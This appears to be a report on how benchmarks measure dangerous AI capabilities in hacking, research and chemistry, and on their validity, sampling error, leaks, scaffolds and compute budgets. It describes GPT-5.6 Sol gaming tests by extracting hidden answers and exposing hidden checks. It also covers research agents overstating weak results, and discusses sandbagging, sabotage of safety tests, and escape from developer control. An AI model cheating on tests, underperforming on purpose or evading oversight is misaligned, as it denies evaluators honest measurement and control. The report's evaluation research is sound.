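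Four of the models in the table reached full control, but Booz Allen's headline finding is that only one, Mythos, can carry out the full attack. Sanabria attributes this apparent conflict to the scoring, which gives full marks only for reliable success, while the other three models succeeded only occasionally. In a second round of tests less than a week later, both Mythos and GPT-6 Astra succeeded reliably. GLM-5.2, one of the models that succeeded occasionally, has open weights.

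Scores on the planted flaw poorly predicted performance on the genuine one. American, Chinese, open and closed models scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw, but only Anthropic's best models identified the genuine flaw, and only Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. Another leading model examined the right component and judged it safe.

Booz Allen calls the network "defended", but the defences it describes are mostly sensors that record what the attacker does. Sanabria assumes that, as in most cyber benchmarks, no security controls or human defenders tried to stop the models. In Booz Allen's own tests, defences designed to deceive and confuse AI attackers cut their success by more than 95%. A 95% reduction would turn a 60% success rate into 3%, a much larger change than the gap between Mythos and GLM-5.2 on the kill chain. The figure needs outside confirmation, because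 Booz Allen (2026) announced a product of this kind together with the index.

Sanabria also points out that Booz Allen gives no account of costs. A five-figure computing bill would deter many criminals, even if the attack worked reliably. But the low scores may understate what a determined group could achieve, because Booz Allen tested the models without a scaffold, and an attack scaffold brought a Claude Sonnet model close to Mythos's performance. Booz Allen expects most models to manage the full attack within six months.

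### Programming

In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, an AI system receives the code of a real project and a description of a problem. It passes if its repair satisfies a set of automatic checks, some of which reject correct repairs. The best score in the February table from Zhuo and colleagues is 78.8%, compared with 28.9% on CyberGym, where the system must produce an input that triggers a flaw in a large project. They attribute the difference to the amount of analysis required. A repair task often concerns a short piece of code, while a CyberGym task does not indicate where in the project the flaw is. Skill at repairing software is therefore only weak evidence that a system can attack it.

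METR's tasks cover a wider range. Its original set included 66 small steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. It also included research problems on which most experts can make progress in 8 hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longest tasks, in which the system must write code that processes payments and recognises duplicates across time zones and currencies. The specification runs to 3,000 words, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

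Long tasks like this are scarce, which makes the best models hard to rate. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to estimate its limit from. In November 2026 METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

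METR has listed several ways its original tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes the list. A computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. An attack on a company differs in most of these respects. The defenders are other agents, and one mistake can reveal the intruder. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model could carry out a 12-hour intrusion unnoticed.

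Programming skill leads to harm indirectly, and most people use it for legitimate work such as repairing a payment system. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, it concentrated on two dangers. AI systems might automate AI research, which would bring more dangerous models sooner, or a model might escape its developer's control and keep copies of itself running. Both could happen before a developer releases the model, so limits on public access would not prevent them. Both also require much more than programming skill, including some ability to decide what is worth doing.

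### Research

Many research tests measure an outcome that a computer can check. thezvi lists five that OpenAI uses for what it calls AI self-improvement. In one, the model receives the code and logs of a failed experiment and must identify why it failed. In another, it must write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program does. The other three concern training, such as reducing the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI released to the public after rating it "High" for self-improvement.

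Such tests begin after somebody has chosen the problem and defined success. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The two tasks cover only a little of what judgement involves, but designing a good test is a normal part of METR's own research.

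In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on complete research projects. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, further credits for experiments, and open access to the web. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. The original researchers graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

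The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The research ideas were reasonable and resembled those of the original researchers. The agents then tested these ideas on small datasets, some artificial, and presented inconclusive negative results as important findings.

Both agents also used their resources badly. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. During the project they obtained dozens of reviews from other AI tools, none of which recommended acceptance. Those reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats, so they were weaker at starting a better study than at detecting a bad one.

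Two papers can't establish a general success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limitations because anonymous conference review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first scaffold is less likely to explain them. But both models are now several months old, and Opus 4.8's poor result does not rule out success by its successors.

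OpenAI's internal data suggests that its agents are steadily improving at shorter research tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports a 58% success rate for analysis.

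These figures imply a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours or less on OpenAI's real work. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, because they favour tasks with a clear right answer. The comparison is loose because the two organisations used different tasks and estimated human time differently, but it is consistent with the results of *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's general index.

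Naam's objection probably applies less to hacking than to research. Intruders know at once when they have gained control of a network, whereas researchers may argue for months about whether a study answered its question. Hacking therefore resembles the tasks models do best, where success is easy to check. If models do worse in real research than on research benchmarks, that is weak evidence of an equally large gap in hacking.

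METR estimates that AI doubles the pace of Anthropic's progress, according to Newsroom America. Research skill can cause harm through sabotage as well as through faster research. OpenAI's account of the dangers, quoted by thezvi, includes a model that alters the results of safety tests or misleads researchers about an experiment. Such sabotage could pass for ordinary work and make a later model more dangerous. A model would need access to the research and a propensity to sabotage it, and a research score measures neither.

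### Hazardous knowledge

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the testing company Scale AI published in October 2026 with a US government standards centre. The questions cover topics such as how to design or produce a molecule, where the same answer could serve a peaceful or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

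The test also covers how models judge and respond to risk. They often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's risk was, and they answered most questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Scale found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. A more accurate model that responded to risk in the same way would give out more usable information.

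Scale's research lead says the aim is to find out how much uplift a novice can get. Accuracy alone doesn't measure that. Testers would have to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't.

### From test to harmful act

The table puts the tests in order, from the furthest from a harmful act to the closest.

| Test | What the system does | What must still happen before anyone is harmed |
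| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's self-improvement tests, Kirgis and colleagues' projects | Studies or improves AI models | The research produces a more dangerous model, and that model causes harm |
| SWE-bench Verified, METR's software tasks | Writes or repairs ordinary software | A person or the system itself applies the skill to something harmful |
| DualChem | Answers chemistry questions | Somebody obtains materials, does the laboratory work and uses the product |
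| Cybench | Solves hacking puzzles | The skill carries over to real software, and an attacker uses it |
| BountyBench, ExploitGym | Finds or exploits real flaws | An attacker reaches a victim who still runs the flawed software |
| AISI's ranges, kill-chain part of the Cyber Weapon Index | Takes over a test network | An attacker does the same to a real network despite its defenders |

The middle of this order is debatable. A state with a chemical industry could act on a correct DualChem answer fairly quickly, while a Cybench solution is useless outside the exercise. The bottom row's placement is more certain, because a model that takes over a test network performs the same actions as a real intruder.

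A test near the bottom requires fewer guesses about how its score translates into damage, but the harm it concerns is not necessarily the worst. An intrusion might cost a company a few million dollars, while a chemical weapon could kill many people. An assessor who gave most weight to the tests closest to harm would tend to focus on frequent, limited damage and neglect rarer, much more severe harms.

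## Checking whether a score measures the skill it names

A test that closely resembles an attack can still give a misleading score. It may have too few tasks, or the model may have seen the answers in training or found a way to pass without doing the work. Depending on the fault, the model can look more or less dangerous than it is, so an assessor needs to know which way a score is likely to be wrong.

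### Content, construct and predictive validity

A score can lack validity in several ways. A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover the skill it is supposed to test. A hacking benchmark made up entirely of attacks on websites would have little content validity, because intruders also steal passwords and move between machines. A score has construct validity if it reflects the intended ability rather than, say, memory of the answers. A benchmark might cover every stage of an intrusion and still measure memory if the solutions are online. A score has predictive validity if it predicts results outside the test, such as how often a model can break into real networks.

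*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined benchmark results from a public leaderboard of open models. A common factor extracted from such results often largely reflects the models' size. The single factor that explains 75% of the variance in capability scores may have the same problem. If so, it would badly underestimate a small model trained intensively for hacking. Kearns's alternative method estimates size and ability separately, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that doesn't separate them.

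MMLU, a quiz of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was for years a standard measure of general ability. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models. Ability in science and mathematics correlated at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects, which supply 78% of the questions. Yet the top 50 models by total score omit about 11 of the 50 best suited to scientific work, so even a very high correlation can hide differences between the leading models. Paquin and Jain also conclude that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts, but their evidence for this is weaker, because the text features they use to separate recall from reasoning explain less than 4% of the variation in difficulty.

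Hacking scores can also combine different abilities. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ethan Ho had four models look for flaws in a company website and a simulated water-treatment plant, and scored the disruption they caused separately from the flaws they found. Claude Haiku found 8 of the plant's 10 flaws, but the plant passed only 17% of its checks for normal operation while the model was working. The other three models found one or two flaws each and left the plant running. Ho ran each model only once per site, which is far too few runs to rank them. Still, a security firm that chose Claude Haiku for its high score could have accidentally shut down a customer's plant.

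Predictive validity is the hardest kind to establish because it requires data on what happens outside the test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Such rates count an insult and a working exploit as one failure each. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's score for toxic language need not halve the harm. They also found that benchmarks typically report a single figure with no margin of error.

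### Sampling error

The best Cybench result in the February table was 55%, which is 22 of the 40 exercises. A different 40 exercises of the same kind would probably have given a different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true success rate about 95% of the time. For a share of successes, one good method is the Wilson interval:

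(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 22 of 40 tasks solved, the interval runs from about 40% to 69%. A model with a true success rate of either 45% or 65% could easily have scored 55%.

Ten attempts leave even more room for chance. The ranges given earlier for the two versions of Mythos Preview on AISI's corporate network, 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, are Wilson intervals for 3 and 6 successes in 10. They overlap, so the gap may be due to chance, but overlap doesn't prove that the versions are equally able. A direct comparison is more informative, and it shows that equally able versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts per version to have a good chance of confirming a real rise from 30% to 60%.

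Sampling error matters most when an assessor wants to rule out a harm. A model that fails all ten attempts has an interval of 0% to 28% for its success rate, which is far too wide to rule out cheap attacks on thousands of targets. The criminal in the earlier example broke even at a success rate of 0.4%. Testers would have to see about 960 failures in a row to bring the top of the interval below that.

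The Wilson interval also assumes that the attempts are a random sample of the situations that matter. Ten attempts on one network show how much luck affects results on that network, but not how the model would do on another. METR (2026) deals with part of this problem by grouping its tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks. It then repeatedly draws families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data and recalculates the time horizon to see how much it varies.

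METR has few long tasks, which adds to the sampling error. The leading models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in that range. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. A rating that depends this much on one task is too uncertain to separate two models of similar ability.

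Chance can raise or lower a model's score, but the top score in a long ranking is more likely to be too high than too low, because the top model probably benefited from chance as well as ability.

### Leaked and broken tasks

A model may succeed at a task partly because it saw the solution during training. A task may also be flawed, so that correct work fails or incomplete work passes. OpenAI found both problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks that it released in 2024.

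*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those audited. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The roughly 82 flawed tasks mean that at least about 16% of the benchmark is flawed, and the share is higher if any of the unaudited tasks are flawed too.

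The most common flaw was a check that accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one task, the automatic checks looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In other tasks, the checks tested for repairs the description had not requested.

If all 82 flawed tasks were unsolvable, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures may have come from bad tasks. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. Success on a task that can't be solved from its description alone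 is a clear sign that the answer has leaked.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. This proves that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to each model's score.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a final human judgement, classed 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken. Human engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

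A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had weak checks that let incomplete repairs through, but by the AI-assisted count this was the main fault in only about 30. The model must therefore also have passed some tasks whose requirements were unstated or misleading, and it may have guessed those requirements or seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

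Keeping tasks private reduces the risk of leaks, and comparing results on private and public tasks can reveal leaks that have happened. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left these out, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model is also good at similar tasks elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the drop reflects the influence of a few tasks rather than a leak. A gap between public and private results is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a model memorised anything.

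### Cheating

A model can also pass a test by cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it included code in its intermediate work to reveal the hidden checks.

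METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At METR's estimated pace of one doubling every 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

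Counting cheating as failure understates the model's skill if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success overstates its skill at software work, because the model avoided the work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which METR needed most.

A model that cheats by finding a hole in the test environment and extracting a hidden file has also shown a cybersecurity skill that intruders need. An assessor who records only "failed" loses that information, so it makes sense to report cheating separately from the score. However, METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

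Testers can correct a score only for the cheating they detect. Their main protection against an inflated score is reading records of what the model did, especially when a success was unexpectedly quick or complete.

### Saturation

Unlike time horizons, percentage scores bunch just below the maximum as a benchmark saturates. Lee reports that the best MMLU score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4, and then only to 90.2% with GPT-4.1 in 2025. The practical maximum is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

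A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation shows up as an uncertainty interval that becomes very wide at the top. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, and METR says none takes more than 30. The 71-hour and 270-hour estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from extending a fitted curve well past the longest task.

Near that limit, METR's results also depend heavily on which curve it fits to the data. As a test, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the curve. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

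Longer tasks would solve much of the problem, and METR's November version includes some, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could spare several weeks.

When percentage scores saturate, people usually underestimate the gap between a new model and its predecessors. A time horizon measured on saturated tasks can be too high or too low, as the Opus 4.6 example shows.

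### Awareness of being tested

A model that detects it is being tested may follow rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately perform worse than it could. Deliberate underperformance would be especially serious for a danger rating, because the low score would understate what the model can do.

The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found the model far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. The model may have been less aware of the tests, or aware without saying so, and OpenAI's documentation acknowledges both possibilities. METR observed substantial reasoning by the model about the test environment.

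METR's results show a model cheating to raise its scores, which is the opposite of deliberate underperformance. METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. That concern would be reasonable, but it means neither a high nor a low rate of observed misbehaviour is reassuring without other evidence.

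No simple sign reveals this problem. A model that does much worse in tests than in similar ordinary work deserves suspicion, though weak elicitation or a refusal can produce the same gap. An assessor who can't rule out underperformance should treat a low score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Witkin's criticism of METR's tasks

Witkin argued in January 2026 that METR's time horizons are too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. METR had acknowledged that its tasks differ from real work and rated them for "messiness". No model in its original study succeeded at more than 30% of the tasks in the messier half. Witkin considers this the more important result because those tasks are the most realistic.

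He objects mainly to the human completion times on which the scale depends. METR recruited programmers mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and by his estimate about three people completed each task. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that only the fastest could expect. The programmers also lacked experience with the particular software. When METR timed its own engineers on problems in its own code, they were 5 to 18 times faster than outside programmers. A task rated at five hours might therefore take a specialist one hour or less.

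In the same month, METR (2026) published a list of caveats by a main author on its time-horizon paper. The list answers critics in general and does not mention Witkin. The author agrees that people overstate the precision of the figures, and has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The author also accepts that top engineers would be faster. But METR left out failed attempts by its programmers, and counting them would have lengthened its estimates of human times.

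Time horizons vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a four-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of two to six minutes on these screen-based tasks.

The author defends the trend rather than the individual figures. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the error may be larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. As a rough calculation, suppose one-minute tasks are timed correctly, but a specialist needs only a fifth of the rated time for an eight-hour task. Progress from the short task to the long one is then 6.6 doublings instead of 8.9, so a doubling time of 7 months becomes about 9.5 months. If the specialist is 18 times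 faster, it becomes about 13 months. Growth would be much slower but still exponential.

METR later estimated, in its March analysis, that 80% of individual human times were probably within a factor of three of the true value. Correcting for error in the times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. This correction deals with random error, so it doesn't fully answer Witkin's complaint that the programmers were the wrong people to time.

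In the comments on Witkin's essay in Transformer, one reader objected that the graph must justify at least a small change of mind. A reply, apparently from Witkin, said it justified none, except for someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all. That seems too strong, because errors of this size can't explain a rise from seconds to hours. They could easily put a model on the wrong side of an eight-hour limit, though.

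The right human comparison also depends on the harm. METR's own engineers are the right comparison for a company that wants to replace engineers like them. An intruder usually faces an unfamiliar network, so the slower times of outside programmers may be a better comparison for hacking.

### Errors that overstate danger and errors that understate it

Leaked answers, weak checks and undetected cheating make a model look more capable than it is. Overly strict checks and deliberate underperformance make it look less capable. Both kinds of error can occur in the same benchmark and partly cancel out.

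Suppose a model solves 22 of 40 hacking tasks, or 55%. Auditors then find that the solutions to 3 of the solved tasks had leaked, and that the checks on 4 of the failed tasks rejected correct answers. Without those seven tasks, the score is 19 of 33, or 58%, with an interval of 41% to 73%. This is close to the original score, but the auditors would have reported 51% if they had looked only for leaks, and 61% if they had looked only for overly strict checks.

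A developer advertising a model's programming skill has reason to look harder for checks that reject correct answers, because fixing them raises the score. If a high hacking score would trigger burdensome protections, the developer has more reason to look for leaks, which inflate the score. An outside auditor should look for both kinds of error and decide which tasks to exclude before seeing how that changes the score.

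An overstated score may lead a developer to restrict a model that is safe to release, which costs money and deprives defenders of a useful tool, while an understated score may lead it to release a model that can do serious damage. Someone who wants to rule out a harm should therefore concentrate on errors that understate ability. A leaked answer, for example, hardly matters if the model failed anyway.

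Sometimes no correction produces a usable number. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR instead relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results, and METR's post doesn't show whether cheating or leaks affected them too.

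## How tools, software and computing budget change a system's ability

Even a score free of leaks, cheating and broken tasks may describe a model in only one setup. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The model scored 62.7% in one scaffold (the software around the model) and 99.9% in another on the same day.

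### One model in two scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for both scaffolds at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Four of these settings are enough to show the pattern.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
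| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two scaffolds differ in what information they keep. The Standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it shortens long conversations by replacing the earlier part with a summary (compaction).

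The two headline figures come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The effort setting heavily affects the score in the Standard scaffold but hardly affects it in the Provider Adapter. Better memory made the runs cost less, so the higher score didn't come from spending more.

OpenAI had found the same weakness in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as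 much text. OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with OpenAI's finding.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, because the Standard scaffold allows a fair comparison between companies and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Someone estimating danger needs the Provider Adapter score, since a criminal who pays for a model will use its memory features too. But the two kinds of score aren't comparable with each other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard scaffold. That comparison makes Astra look about 13 times as good, but its score was about 8 times as high as Sol's when both used the Standard scaffold.

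### Tools and permissions

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third scaffold, where the model could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, plus a script that compared its predictions with what happened. A model can use code for the parts of a task that it does unreliably, such as searching thousands of possible moves. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

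Giving a model ready-made specialist programs can have the same effect. Booz Allen found that an attack scaffold brought a Claude Sonnet model close to the performance of the much stronger Mythos. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call the improvement from giving a model restricted assets "asset gain". A state agency's private collection of software flaws would be one such asset. No public benchmark would include it, so a published score can't show how useful the model would be to that agency.

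Network access lets a model look up documentation and, in an intrusion, reach a live target. It also exposes the model to distractions that a closed test lacks. Bengio and colleagues report that a simple pop-up advertisement can derail an agent's whole task. A test with open web access may also measure how well the model finds published answers.

Permission to act without approval improves a model's ability mainly by letting it correct itself more often, not by adding knowledge. The model gets the result of each action at once, whereas a model that needs a person's approval for every command can make far fewer corrections in an hour. Permission has a larger effect on harm, because a bad command then takes effect before anyone has read it.

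### Computing budgets

Testers usually stop a run after a fixed number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons for hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, but says it keeps results comparable over time. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and also on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

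By July 2026 AISI was also estimating horizons at 50 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the larger budget raises the 80% horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. As of May, the longest task in the set took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, so the estimated doubling time is more than a third shorter.

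A fixed budget distorts the results because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI roughly estimates that a system needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine a long horizon.

In AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", models complete more of the attack's 32 steps when they use more tokens, up to the 100 million AISI allows. No model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million limit, every model would therefore have had zero completions, including the one that finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI expected results to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

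In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) counted a model as having levelled off if its score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. At 100 million tokens, three of the five models they examined on the corporate network were still improving. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after completing few steps and the newer version of Mythos Preview after completing most of them. More tokens alone would probably not have made Sonnet 4.5 a capable intruder.

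On AISI's smaller hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

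The first of these increases is cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. At those prices, a run 25 times as long would cost between $250 and $1,500. Even ordinary criminals could realistically have a large computing budget, so a test with a small one is a poor basis for ruling out an attack.

Extra tokens help much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 10 million tokens per question on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that testers normally run with 16,000, and the average score rose by only 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget also added 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computing helps on tasks where the model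 can search, revise and check its work. Hacking is one of these tasks, because a model can try an exploit and see whether it works.

The ranking of two models can reverse as the computing budget grows. Developers often improve a model by rewarding correct answers while cutting off its output at a fixed length. *Budget Internalization* (2026) examined six models trained this way on competition mathematics. They scored 12 to 47 points higher than the same models without this training at the length used in training, but 17 to 35 points lower at the largest budgets tested. An assessor who saw only one of these results would misrank the two versions for anyone using the other budget.

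### The arithmetic of trying again

Much of the benefit of a larger budget comes from retrying failed steps. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the attack. The chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the model can try each step twice, it fails a step only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The chance of success rises to 0.99¹⁰, or 90%.

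Repeating the whole task also raises the chance of success. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). The same model could therefore be rated 30% or 83%, depending on how many attempts the test allows.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, that the model or its user notices every failure, and that failures cost nothing.

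The assumption that attempts are independent is the least realistic of these. If a model scores 30% because it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, five attempts still give 30%. Real models fall between this case and full independence. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, models solved about 42% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam with 5 million tokens per question, and about 30% with 64,000. When the 5 million tokens were split across ten separate runs, each run had 500,000 and so should have succeeded at least 30% of the time. Ten independent attempts at 30% would solve 97% of the questions between them, but the ten runs solved 61% because their failures were concentrated on the same questions.

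Attempts within one long run can be even more closely related. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving other AI models. On the harder problems, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and seldom found a better one.

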